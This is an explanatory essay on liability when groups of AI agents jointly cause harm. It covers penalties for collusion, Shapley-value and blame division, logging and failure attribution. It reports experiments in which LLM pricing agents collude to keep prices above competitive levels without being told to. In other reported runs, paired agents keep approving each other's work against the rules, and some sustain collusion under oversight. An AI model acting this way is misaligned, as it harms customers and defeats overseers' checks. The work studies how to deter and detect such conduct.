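The best evidence on penalties for groups of AI agents comes from studies of collusion among sellers. Collusion is a joint harm because customers overpay only while no seller undercuts the others. Fish and others put pairs of GPT-4 agents in a simulated market for 300 rounds, and prices settled above the competitive level although nobody had told the agents to collude.

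Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with the model DeepSeek-V3.1 and tested three remedies. In the table's index, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

| Remedy | Collusion index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
| A warning in the instructions that the market is under observation | 0.24 |
| Damages deducted from each seller's profit | 0.08 |
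| A third seller that sets random prices | −0.37 |

The agents did not know how the damages worked and saw only their reduced profits. Garra found no clear sign in their written plans that they had noticed a regulator. A penalty can therefore work even if the agent neither understands it nor is trained on it, as long as the agent sees the effect on its profit after every decision.

The study is small, with seven runs for each remedy. The problem also depended on how the instructions were worded. When they mentioned that lower prices usually sell more, the agents priced slightly below the competitive level without any remedy. More importantly, the damages depended partly on each seller's own overcharge. A regulator can calculate this because prices are public, but most joint harms have no such figure for each agent.

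In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in which pairs of agents chose how much to produce of several goods, with 90 runs under each set of rules. With no rules, half the runs ended in severe collusion. Banning collusion in the agents' instructions made no reliable difference. When a separate program looked for signs of collusion in the public market results and enforced published sanctions, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs.

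Collusion may be harder to end than to prevent. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reports an experiment in which two agents check each other's code. The rules allow an agent to accept the other's work only if it has received the complete log, but the messages they can exchange are too short to contain it. An agent earns 10 points for a correct verdict, which usually favours accepting anyway. Once a pair had accepted each other's work twice, Cahyono saved its history and continued the experiment from that point under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents went on accepting.

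| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stopped, and the agents knew | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each improper acceptance cost 10 points, with no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| The reward stopped, and both agents lost their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

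The unexplained penalty had no significant effect on any model. This is partly because the 10 points only cancelled the reward for correctly accepting good work, and the agents had just four more rounds to learn. A heavier or longer penalty might have worked. Still, the theory assumes that behaviour changes when the payoffs do, and these agents mostly behaved as before. Explaining the penalty helped a great deal with one model and only a little with the other two.

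Replacing one of the two agents worked no better while the reward continued. Collusion returned within five rounds in half of the GPT-6-Luna runs and in most or all runs with the other models, and it usually returned even if the replacement was a different model. Removing the cause ended the collusion at once. When Cahyono let complete logs through and planted faulty code, the formerly colluding agents accepted the code in only 2 of 135 cases. But breaking a rule that nobody can satisfy is milder than fixing prices, so other kinds of collusion may be harder to end.

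A regulator also cannot tell from prices alone what keeps them high. Tran and Yu found that agents trained against the copying rival and agents trained against the undercutting rival earned the same cartel-level profits when paired with themselves. But only those trained against the undercutting rival would punish a seller that cut its price, and only in four of nine training runs. A penalty based on total harm treats both cases alike, which is reasonable because customers lose the same amount. But a regulator that wants to break up the collusion needs to know whether the agents would retaliate, because if they wouldn't, one new seller with lower prices might be enough.

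### How agents differ from farms

Agents that run on the same model may all make the same mistake, whereas farmers make different ones. If the model complies with a group fine, every deployer can count on the others to comply, which solves the trust problem. If the model misjudges the threshold, all the agents fail together.

Agents can also adapt within minutes, but only to information they receive. Garra's agents received their reduced profit figures after every round. A monthly tax bill would arrive after an agent had made thousands of decisions, so it would change the agent's behavior only if the deployer redesigned the agent. A platform that wants agents to respond directly could show them the charge as it accrues.

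Agents can also communicate with far less effort than people need to hold meetings. Hadfield and Koh add that agents may be able to read each other's source code, which would let them make commitments that people cannot. Deployers' agents could use these abilities to agree on precautions or to collect the rewards that some ambient taxes offer. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers colluded more when they could send each other messages. Oversight reduced the collusion, but agents under time pressure could still sustain it.

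Banning an agent or damaging its reputation has little effect when its deployer can start another in seconds, so the penalty has to cost the deployer money. Extra copies of an agent can also distort rules that divide responsibility for the harm by contribution, such as the Shapley value.

But an adjustable number of agents is useful to whoever designs the system. Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, analyses a designer who sees only a noisy measure of a team's total output and chooses both the size of the team and each agent's reward per unit of output. For a team of *n* agents, the best reward is

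*b* = *q* ÷ (1 + *rcσ*²*G*(*n*))

where *q* is the value of a unit of output, *r* the agents' dislike of risk, *c* the cost of effort, *σ*² the basic noise and *G*(*n*) the rate at which noise grows with the team. More noise calls for weaker rewards if the size of the team is fixed. If the designer can also change the size, it is better to do most of the adjusting there. When *G*(*n*) = *n*², for example, the best reward is always half of *q*, and doubling *σ* halves the best team size.

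A platform with 20 agents and increasingly erratic outages might therefore split the agents into two groups of ten on separate servers and measure each group's outages separately, instead of lowering the charge. The reward stays exactly constant only if *G* is a power of *n*, and Ray assumes that all agents are identical, dislike risk and respond precisely to their rewards. Only two of Malenfant's five models responded precisely throughout.

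## Can the harm be divided by each agent's contribution?

To impose an ambient tax or a group fine, a regulator only has to measure the total harm. If it can also work out how much harm smaller groups of the agents would have caused, it can instead charge each deployer for its agent's contribution. This is easy when the agents' effects add up. When they interact, the harm an agent adds depends on which other agents are present, so the regulator needs a rule for turning its several possible contributions into one charge.

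Suppose agent A publishes wrong stock figures for a warehouse, and agents B and C order goods based on them. No agent causes a loss alone, and B and C cause none together. A and either one of the others cause a loss of $60,000, and all three cause a loss of $90,000. The best-known rule for dividing the $90,000 is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It assigns each agent its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the agents could have joined.

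| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 50 | 20 | 20 |

A therefore pays $50,000, and B and C pay $20,000 each. A pays more because no harm occurs without it, whereas B and C can partly replace each other.

A formula gives the same result without listing every order. Let *v*(*S*) be the harm that a group *S* of agents would have done without the others, *s* the number of agents in the group and *n* the number of agents overall. Agent *i*'s share is

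*φ*ᵢ = Σ [*s*!(*n* − *s* − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum covers every group that does not include *i*, even the empty one. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. For A, the formula gives 0 × 1/3 + 60 × 1/6 + 60 × 1/6 + 90 × 1/3 = 50.

### The axioms

Many other averages are possible, and the argument for this one rests on axioms, which are conditions that a fair division should meet. As Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, explain, the economist Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets these three:

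- The shares add up to the whole harm. Game theorists call this efficiency, but it is the condition of budget balance and has nothing to do with efficient caution.
- Two agents that add the same amount to every group pay the same (symmetry).
- An agent's share depends only on what it adds to each group, and never falls when those amounts rise (monotonicity).

Besides symmetry and full division, Shapley's proof assumed that an agent that never adds any harm has no share of it, and that dividing two losses separately gives the same result as dividing their sum. Napel and Welter (2022), in *Responsibility for Cartel Damages*, connect conditions like these to the compensation of a cartel's victims. For instance, a member's share should not depend on the currency or on whether a court handles several losses together. The same reasoning would apply to pricing agents that jointly overcharge their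 customers.

### Charging marginal contributions instead

A simpler rule charges each agent the actual harm minus the harm that would have occurred without that agent. In the warehouse example, A would pay 90, and B and C would pay 30 each. These payments total 150, which is more than the loss of 90.

Van Velthoven and van Wijck (2009) recount in *Additive and Non-Additive Risk Factors in Multiple Causation* that Miceli and Segerson proposed such a charge in 1991, with the state collecting the surplus as a fine. Like the difference reward used to train agents, the charge raises an agent's bill by a dollar for each dollar of harm the agent adds.

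But if the agents' harms overlap, the charges add up to too little. In *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, Lando and Schweizer (2021) give the example of two firms that can each pollute a river. If one pollutes, 70 fish die, and if both do, 100 die. Each fish is worth one unit of money, and avoiding pollution costs each firm 49. The best outcome is for neither to pollute. But when both pollute, each firm's marginal contribution is only 30, so neither will spend 49 to avoid a charge of 30.

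The Shapley value works better here. When both firms pollute, each pays the average of 70 and 30, which is 50, so avoiding pollution is just worthwhile. In the lake example, where five factories dump and any four would have killed the fish, each factory's marginal contribution is zero, but its Shapley share is $20,000. A factory charged that share would store its portion safely if storage cost $10,000, but not if it cost $30,000.

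In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) compared methods of assigning blame in a simulation with four agents. Marginal contributions assigned more total blame than there was loss when any one agent could have prevented the failure, and no blame when prevention required two agents to change their behaviour. The Shapley value assigned blame equal to the total loss in every case.

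### How much a Shapley share deters

A share that seems fair after the harm may still give agents too little reason to avoid it. Suppose that harm equals the square of the agents' total activity, as it might on a service that slows down for everybody as traffic grows. Let *x*ᵢ be agent *i*'s activity and *X* the total. If agent *i* joins a group whose activity is *Y*, it adds

(*Y* + *x*ᵢ)² − *Y*² = *x*ᵢ² + 2*x*ᵢ*Y*

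Averaged over all orders, half of the other agents' activity comes before agent *i*, so *Y* averages (*X* − *x*ᵢ)/2. The Shapley share is therefore

*φ*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ² + *x*ᵢ(*X* − *x*ᵢ) = *x*ᵢ*X*

Each agent simply pays for the harm in proportion to its activity. If it does slightly more, its bill rises at a rate of *X* + *x*ᵢ, while the harm rises at a rate of 2*X*. With *n* equally active agents, the fraction of the extra harm that an agent pays for is

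(*X* + *x*ᵢ) ÷ 2*X* = (*n* + 1) ÷ 2*n*

This share is 75% for two agents and 60% for five, and it approaches 50% as the group grows. Splitting the bill equally does much worse, since each of five agents would pay for only 20% of any harm it added.

The missing 40% affects how deployers behave. Suppose each unit of activity earns a deployer $20 and harm is *X*² dollars. Five deployers would then behave as follows.

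| Rule | Total activity | Harm | Earnings minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50 | $2,500 | −$1,500 |
| Shapley value | 16.7 | $278 | $56 |
| Marginal contribution | 10 | $100 | $100 |

Dividing the harm by Shapley value avoids the disastrous result of an equal split, but it achieves only 56% of the possible benefit and leaves almost three times the optimal amount of harm. Charging each agent for its marginal contribution gives the best result, but if the five agents are equally active, the regulator collects $180 for $100 of harm.

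*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), which uses Shapley values to divide a score among language-model agents during training, therefore goes too far in concluding that this division prevents free riding.

### Budget balance again

Holmstrom's theorem does not apply directly, because it concerns a regulator that sees only the total harm, whereas the Shapley share depends on each agent's activity. Even so, with two agents, no rule whose bills add up to the harm can deter fully unless the harm is additive.

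With three or more agents, a balanced rule can sometimes deter fully. Suppose harm is again the square of total activity, two agents each do one unit, and a third does nothing. The harm is 4, and each active agent's marginal contribution is 3. One balanced rule charges the active agents 3 each and pays the surplus of 2 to the idle one. It deters fully, but it would encourage companies to register agents that do nothing.

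The conflict disappears if harm is additive. In the five-deployer example, each deployer's Shapley share is the harm its own agent adds, so each takes the efficient 2 units of caution and the payments exactly cover the customers' loss. The obstacle in that example is that the regulator cannot see how much caution each deployer takes.

Additive risks work in the same way, as van Velthoven and van Wijck show. Suppose a loss has a 10% chance of happening by bad luck, A's carelessness adds 20 percentage points, and B's adds 10. If the loss occurs, A should pay half, because it added 20 of the 40 points. On average, A then pays 20% of the loss, which equals the risk it added. The victim bears the quarter due to luck.

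### Paying more for doing better

The Shapley value can even penalize an improvement. Suppose agents A and B together cause harm of 100, but neither would cause any alone, so each deployer pays 50. A's deployer could install a new version that reduces the joint harm to 90 but would cause 60 alone. A's share would then be 75, the average of the harm it would add without B (60) and with B (90). The upgrade would save the victims 10 but cost A's deployer an extra 25, because of the harm A would have caused if B had been absent.

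Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that no rule can always meet four conditions at once: divide the whole loss, treat equal contributors equally, assign no blame to agents that contribute nothing, and never blame an agent more for behaviour that improves the result. Marginal contributions meet the last three conditions but do not add up to the loss. Triantafyllou and colleagues instead propose a method that leaves part of the loss unassigned, and even then it rewards better behaviour only under certain conditions.

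A negligence rule can restore the incentives. Under the rule Lando and Schweizer consider, a deployer that takes the required care pays nothing, and the careless deployers divide the harm above the level that would have occurred if everyone had been careful. They prove that dividing this harm by Shapley shares leads to an efficient result.

Any deployer can escape liability by taking the required care, so in a stable outcome none spends more on caution and damages together than that care would cost. Across all deployers, then, caution and the extra harm together cost no more than careful behaviour by everyone. Since careful behaviour by everyone is the cheapest outcome for society, a stable outcome must be just as cheap.

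This proof works for any division that covers all the extra harm, so only fairness can justify choosing the Shapley value over an equal split. The rule also requires a court to set the right standard for each deployer and check whether the deployer met it. The court cannot check this if the deployer's caution is a hidden action.

### Splitting one agent into copies

A deployer can sometimes lower its Shapley share by running extra copies of its agent. Suppose that a loss occurs only if A publishes a false price and at least one of B and C trades on it. If the agents are added in a random order, A completes the harmful combination unless it comes first, so it bears two-thirds of the loss, and B and C bear a sixth each. If B and C are copies run by the same deployer, that deployer bears a third of the loss, whereas it would bear half if it ran only B.

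If A's deployer instead runs two copies of A that publish the same false price, the loss needs only one of the two publishers and one of the two traders. All four agents are then in the same position, so each is assigned a quarter of the loss, and A's deployer pays half instead of two-thirds. With *k* copies, it pays 2 ÷ (*k* + 2) of the loss.

| Copies of A | A's deployer pays | B and C together pay |
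|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 40% | 60% |
| 10 | 17% | 83% |

The loss is the same in every row. The extra copies make each other unnecessary, so the deployers of B and C bear more of the loss.

A company can also reduce its share by splitting its activity between subsidiaries, without duplicating any of it. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, describe a salmon pond in which more than 75 units of a chemical are lethal. One firm pours in 50 units and two others pour in 30 each. Like A, the large firm needs either one of the others to cause the harm, so its share is two-thirds. If two subsidiaries had each poured in 25 of its 50 units, any three of the four polluters would have killed the fish, and the subsidiaries would have paid half between them.

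Splitting an agent can also increase its deployer's share. If A's deployer divides the agent into a planner and a publisher, and the harm occurs only when both act, the deployer's share rises from two-thirds to five-sixths. The rule would therefore reward deployers for running redundant copies and penalize them for dividing work among specialized agents, although neither choice changes the harm. Splitting has no effect if harm is additive or equals the square of total activity, because each share is then proportional to the agent's activity.

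The obvious remedy is to treat all of one owner's agents as a single player. A's deployer then goes back to paying two-thirds, however many copies it runs. This also makes some owners pay more. If one company owns both B and C, it pays a half when they count as one player, up from a third when they count as two. The increase is reasonable because B and C are no longer separate alternatives.

The remedy works only if the regulator can trace agents to their owners. Even then, A's deployer could get around it by paying an unrelated company to run the second copy. The deployer's share would fall from two-thirds to a quarter, and the other company would take on a quarter. Both gain if the fee is between a quarter and five-twelfths of the expected loss. To prevent this, a regulator would need to treat a company and any others acting on its instructions as one player.

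### Dividing a bill in court

Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to share joint liability*, apply the Shapley value to people who jointly caused a loss. They first look for judgments to which no group of wrongdoers could object. Under such a judgment, a group pays at least its potential damage, which is the harm it would have caused without the others, and no more than its additional damage, which is the total harm minus what the others would have caused without it.

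In the warehouse example, these limits allow A's bill to be anything from 30 to 90, so a court could divide the loss equally or make A pay for all of it. If harms overlap, no judgment satisfies the limits. In Lando and Schweizer's river example, each firm would have to pay at least 70 and at most 30.

The approach works best when wrongdoers act one after another and each makes the damage worse. The Shapley value then splits any added damage equally among everyone who had acted by that point, so nobody pays for damage that occurred before they acted. Suppose one agent makes an accounting error that costs $30,000, and two more agents rely on it in turn, each adding another $30,000. The first agent pays $30,000 + $15,000 + $10,000 = $55,000, the second pays $15,000 + $10,000 = $25,000, and the third pays $10,000.

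If a court thinks that one party behaved worse than another, a weighted Shapley value can reflect this by dividing each layer unequally. Ferey and Dehez find the same logic in the English case of *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001). A bank employee with a leg weakened by polio tripped on the bank's badly kept forecourt, and a hospital then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The court put the loss from the fall at £53,945 and the further loss from the amputation at £112,008. It held the bank 25% responsible for the amputation and the hospital trust 75%.

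| Division | Bank | Hospital trust |
|---|---|---|
| The court's weights (25% and 75%) | £81,947 | £84,006 |
| Equal weights | £109,949 | £56,004 |

The weights moved £28,002 from one party to the other, and no axiom determines them. But the calculation requires a court to state separately how much damage each event added and how badly each party behaved.

Ferey and Dehez care more about fairness than incentives, and they acknowledge that the two can conflict. With two successive wrongdoers, efficient deterrence may require the first to pay for the whole loss and the second to pay again for the part it added. They suggest that a court could choose the division with the best incentives from among those that nobody can object to. That would be a compromise, because the payments in each of these divisions add up to only the loss.

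### Dividing a group's blame

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) begins with an example in which 100 fishermen share a lake. If at least ten overfish, all the fish die. Each fisherman expects ten others to overfish anyway, so he overfishes too, and the fish die. Each was right that he could not have changed the result alone, so if blame depends on individual influence, almost nobody is to blame.

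Their solution is to blame the group first and then divide the blame. A group is blameworthy if it could have made the bad outcome less likely at a reasonable cost:

blame = (fall in the probability of harm) × (*N* − extra cost) ÷ *N*

Here *N* determines how much a high cost excuses inaction. If a group could have reduced the chance of an outage by 40 percentage points at a cost of 25, and *N* is 100, its blame is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. Friedenberg and Halpern apply this calculation to the best alternative open to each group, then use the Shapley value to divide the whole group's blame among its members.

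Under this definition, a group has less blame to divide if coordinating would have been hard for its members. If the fishermen had no common language, their group has little blame, but if they could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing, it has a lot. Because AI agents can communicate easily, a group of them would tend to get more blame than a group of people who could hardly communicate. But the agents would get less blame if their deployers had prevented them from communicating.

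The results also depend on the agents' beliefs. In one example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill that everyone agrees is good, and five members vote no. One of them thought that each colleague was 60% likely to vote yes, that members could raise these chances by pressuring each other, and that changing her vote would cost her 2,000. Her blame is about 0.073, out of 0.390 for the group. If changing her vote had cost only 500, her blame would have been about 0.120. If she had thought each colleague only 40% likely to vote yes, it would have been about 0.125.

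A court that used this method for AI agents would have to decide which beliefs to use. Friedenberg and Halpern allow either the agent's own beliefs or those that society thinks it should have had. The second option seems safer for language models, because under the first a deployer could reduce its agent's blame by keeping the agent ignorant of the harm it might do.

Some philosophers deny that such a division always makes sense. Friedenberg and Halpern cite Cooper (1968), who compared a group's responsibility to the taste of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine and not from a definite amount of flavour in each. On this view, the axiom that all the blame must go to individuals is mistaken. The objection is strong if a Shapley share is supposed to measure something that already existed, but weaker if the share is only a way to divide the cost of the harm, which somebody has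 to pay.

### Choosing what would have happened instead

Every Shapley share depends on hypothetical harms as well as the actual one. With three agents, there are seven possible groups, and only the full group acted, so someone has to decide how much harm each of the other six would have caused.

Dividing the harm this way requires a baseline, an assumption about how an agent outside the group would have behaved, such as being switched off or acting with proper care. Lando and Schweizer give an example in which the harm from two firms is the square of their total emissions. A emits 15 units and B emits 25, although proper care would have limited each to 10. The total harm is 1,600, of which 400 would have occurred even if both had taken proper care. The Shapley shares are as follows.

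| Baseline for an absent firm | A pays | B pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emits nothing | 600 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Emits 10 units | 300 | 900 | 1,200 |

Changing the baseline halves A's bill but reduces B's by only a tenth. The baseline also determines whether the victims must bear the 400 themselves. Lando and Schweizer note that courts usually compare negligent behaviour with proper care, but may instead compare it with no activity if they cannot tell what proper care would have achieved.

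When agents interact, the division of responsibility can depend entirely on the baseline, meaning what replaces an agent when it is removed. The two driving agents blocked an ambulance because one followed US rules and the other Indian rules. If a removed agent leaves an empty space on the road, neither would have blocked the ambulance alone, so each gets half the responsibility. But on a US road, it seems natural to replace a removed agent with an ordinary driver who pulls over to the right. The agent with Indian rules would still have blocked the ambulance, while the one with US rules would not, so the agent with Indian rules gets all the responsibility. On an Indian road, where the ordinary driver pulls over to the left, the agent with US rules would get all of it.

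The other agents might also have acted differently if one had been absent. If A had never published its false price, B and C might have found another source, perhaps with the same mistake. A regulator that assumes their behaviour would not have changed would then blame A too much. A platform could reduce such disputes by publishing its baseline and calculation method before any harm occurs, though deployers would then know which rule to exploit.

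### The cost of checking every group

Five agents can form 31 groups, 20 can form about a million, and 50 can form more than a quadrillion. Nobody can simulate that many, so the usual shortcut is to sample. A program picks an order at random, adds the agents one at a time, records how much harm each one adds, and repeats this many times. Each agent's average contribution is an estimate of its Shapley value. The estimated shares always add up to the total harm, because the contributions in each order do.

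Individual bills can still be quite wrong. Suppose 50 identical agents use a service, and once a certain number of them act, it overloads and causes a loss of $1 million. Each agent's true share is $20,000. With 1,000 random orders, a typical estimate is off by about $4,400. Reducing the typical error to $1,000 takes 19,600 orders. Each order has up to 50 groups to test, so the program may have to simulate almost a million cases. If the agents are language models whose behaviour varies from run to run, each case may need several runs.

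Sampling would also assign different shares of the harm to identical agents, which breaks the symmetry axiom and would be hard to defend in court. Grouping similar agents solves both problems when their effects are the same. If the 50 agents consist of two types with 25 of each, only the number of each type matters, so there are only 676 combinations to check. For a small group, a regulator might settle for marginal contributions. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that estimates them by replaying an exchange with one message left out.

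More computing power cannot make up for poor knowledge of how the agents behave. When Triantafyllou and colleagues calculated Shapley values from a single best estimate of each agent's behaviour, the results typically blamed agents too much, and the error grew with the uncertainty. They also tested a cautious version that gives each agent the lowest blame consistent with the evidence. It never blamed an agent more than it would have with full knowledge of the agents' behaviour, but it left more of the loss unassigned as uncertainty grew.

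## Can records show what each agent contributed?

In the five-deployer example, each agent adds a separate amount to the outages. If the platform logged what every agent did, it could bill each deployer for its share of the harm instead of using an ambient tax or a group fine. When agents interact, a log alone is not enough, because a regulator also has to work out what would have happened if one of them had acted differently. The regulator therefore needs an ID that links each agent to its deployer, a log that covers every company involved, and a way to rerun events with one agent changed.

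Burgess (2026) points out in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* that different people may design, own and operate the parts of a single agent, such as its language model and its tools. A useful registered identity would therefore list the agent's deployer and the version and owner of each part, not just a name.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes a log that runs from the source data through each decision and action to its effect, with one entry for every handoff between agents. The handoff entries are especially useful when the agents have different owners, because both owners can record the same message and an investigator can compare the two entries.

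### Would the harm have happened anyway?

Under the but-for test, the usual legal test of causation, an action caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. By this test, no one is responsible for causing an overdetermined harm, meaning one that the agents together did more than enough to cause. For example, if five factories each dump one portion of pollutant into a lake and four portions are enough to kill the fish, the fish would still have died if any one factory had dumped nothing.

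Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a degree. Let *k* be the smallest number of other changes that would make an agent's action decisive. Then

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (*k* + 1)

Suppose a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0. Changing one vote would not change the result, so no voter passes the but-for test. But if five of the others had voted for the opponent, the count would have been 6 to 5, and any one of the remaining six could have changed the result. So *k* is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate had won by 6 to 5, each supporter's vote would have been decisive, so *k* would be 0 and the degree 1. At the lake, each factory's degree is 1 if four factories dump and 1/2 if five do.

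These degrees cannot serve directly as shares of damages because they add up to 11/6 in the 11–0 vote and 6 in the 6–5 vote, rather than 1. They can also fail to reflect how many votes or agents each party controls. In an example from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), one voter controls 1,000 votes and another controls one, and both support the winner. If the large voter could have split its votes equally, the single vote would have decided the result, so the small voter's degree is 1/2. A company with one agent could likewise have a degree of 1/2 when the other company has a thousand. A court could use the measure to decide which companies to hold responsible, but it would need another rule, such as the Shapley value, to set the amounts.

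Accurate times can change an agent's degree of responsibility. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, both with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If nobody knows the order, each child's degree of responsibility is 1/2. Once the order is known, Suzy's is still 1/2 but Billy's is zero. Burgess notes that the order of events becomes contentious when the information comes from several sources. Researchers could order the trades in the 2010 flash crash because one exchange had recorded them all. Companies whose agents interact on the open internet would first have to synchronize their clocks to establish the order of events.

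A log also has to include what each party knew. Chockler and Halpern imagine ten marksmen who shoot a prisoner, though only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. Examining the rifles afterwards would show that one marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have zero. But they measure blame by the responsibility a person could have expected beforehand, so each marksman's blame is 1/10. Similarly, if ten deployers take the same risk and one agent happens to trigger the harm, a record of which agent did so does not show that its deployer was the most careless.

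### When agents respond to each other

If one agent had acted differently, others might have too. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because he sees this. The victim survives, but would also have survived without the antidote, since there would have been no poison. A widely used definition of causation still counts the antidote as a cause of the survival, because the poison would have been fatal without it.

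Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) discuss this case in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* and propose a definition that accounts for how each agent's choices depend on what it has observed. In a simulated card game, correcting errors of this kind changed the players' degrees of responsibility by a maximum total of between 50% and 112%, depending on the method. An investigator therefore needs to know how an agent responds to events as well as what it did.

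The methods that Triantafyllou and colleagues propose also prevent an agent from reducing its responsibility by taking more careless steps. Suppose any one of three careless steps is enough to cause a harm, and an agent takes all three. If an investigator counts steps, each one becomes decisive only after two other changes, so the agent's degree of responsibility is 1/3. It would have been 1 if the agent had taken only one careless step. The number of combinations to check grows quickly, so Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, search for likely causes instead of testing every combination.

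Randomness makes the question harder. Suppose agent B buys stock half the time, whether or not agent A sends it a message. One day A sends the message, B buys and the purchase causes a loss. Perhaps B's random choice had nothing to do with the message, and B would have bought anyway. Or perhaps chance determined whether B followed the message or did the opposite, and B would not have bought without the message. Both explanations fit every purchase B has made. Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that the choice between such models can greatly affect conclusions about causes.

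*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) starts from a stricter test than but-for. An agent is responsible only if it could have guaranteed that the harm would not happen, whatever the others did. Suppose two factories, A and B, each hold enough pollutant to kill the fish in a river. If they decide at the same time, neither can guarantee that the fish will live, so neither is responsible if the fish die. If B decides after seeing that A has not dumped its pollutant, B can save the fish and is responsible if it dumps.

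If A dumps first, nobody meets the test for responsibility. But if A had held back, B would have been responsible for any deaths. Jiang and Naumov call A "second-order responsible", because A could have prevented the lack of a responsible party. They prove that if *n* agents each act once, in a known sequence, at least one is always responsible at some order up to *n*. A platform could apply this result by making agents take turns, as give-way signs do for drivers. But the theorem does not cover agents that act repeatedly and at the same time, as many AI agents do, and it does not determine how much anyone should pay.

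### Running events again

Someone reading a log can infer a cause that isn't there. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026), two Salesforce researchers found that 84.9% of successful attacks in a collection of agent tests had arrived through responses from online services. This doesn't show that such responses are an especially dangerous route, because 84.6% of all the tasks the researchers could classify used that route.

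Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a claim about why an agent failed needs an experiment, in which an investigator restores the agent and its surroundings to a moment before the failure, changes only the suspected cause and lets events continue. They also found that restoring a saved state is easy to get wrong. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, using a fixed program in place of a language model. When they restored several copies of a state, the copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

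The saved states did not include the position of the random number generator. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. This kind of record would also show whether B's purchase depended on A's message. But a deployer that rents its model from another company may be unable to repeat a run exactly. It would then have to run both versions many times and compare how often the harm occurred, which gives a probability instead of an answer about a particular day. If the agents belong to different companies, each company would also have to make its agent available for the test.

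### Finding the faulty step in a team of agents

Developers already try to identify which agent caused a failure and at which step, a task called failure attribution. The 2025 benchmark Who&When contains 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents and labels each run with the responsible agent and the decisive step. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), the first methods found the decisive step in 25.5% of the runs in one part of the benchmark and 8.8% in the other.

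Two papers contain the best results since then. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) turns the log into a map of which agent relied on which earlier output. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and traces it back through the handoffs. The table shows the highest score in either paper for any method, including comparison methods.

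| Failed runs | Average length | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, teams assembled by a program | 8.7 steps | 71.4% | 55.2% |
| Who&When, teams designed by hand | 51.6 steps | 72.4% | 36.2% |
| LongRCA, a newer benchmark with longer logs | 156 steps | 54.2% | 23.6% |

The scores come from different methods, and in the tests behind two of them (71.4% and 36.2%), the model also received the correct answer to the task. Even so, the best methods miss the decisive step in almost half of the short runs and more than three-quarters of the long ones. A penalty based on such a method would often fall on the wrong company.

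The layout of the log can matter as much as the model that reads it. Bakish and colleagues raised the accuracy of one older model, Claude Sonnet 4, from 20.6% to 48.4% just by grouping together consecutive steps taken by the same agent. With Luo and colleagues' method, the small model GLM-5.3-Flash found the right step slightly more often than Claude Sonnet 5.5 across all of Who&When.

Failures are harder to attribute in runs with several agents than in runs with one. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves single-agent runs out of its tests because attribution on them is nearly perfect. These runs come from *Who&When Pro*, a set of 12,326 failures, each made by replaying a successful run exactly up to some point and then inserting an error. The correct answer is therefore known. This design also guarantees that every failure has a single culprit, but a joint harm has no single culprit.

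The labels in other benchmarks are less certain. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), experts labelled 220 failures and at first agreed only moderately about which step was decisive. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends combining several models' answers because a failure can have more than one reasonable explanation. *Structural Baselines Matter* adds that scores are distorted because a program can do well by guessing where errors usually occur.

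Almost all of this work concerns teams with one owner and one log. Chen and colleagues ran the systems themselves, so they could intercept every message to and from the language models. They then removed parts of the record to see how much accuracy fell.

| Available record | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full record, including inputs and system design | 66% | 30% |
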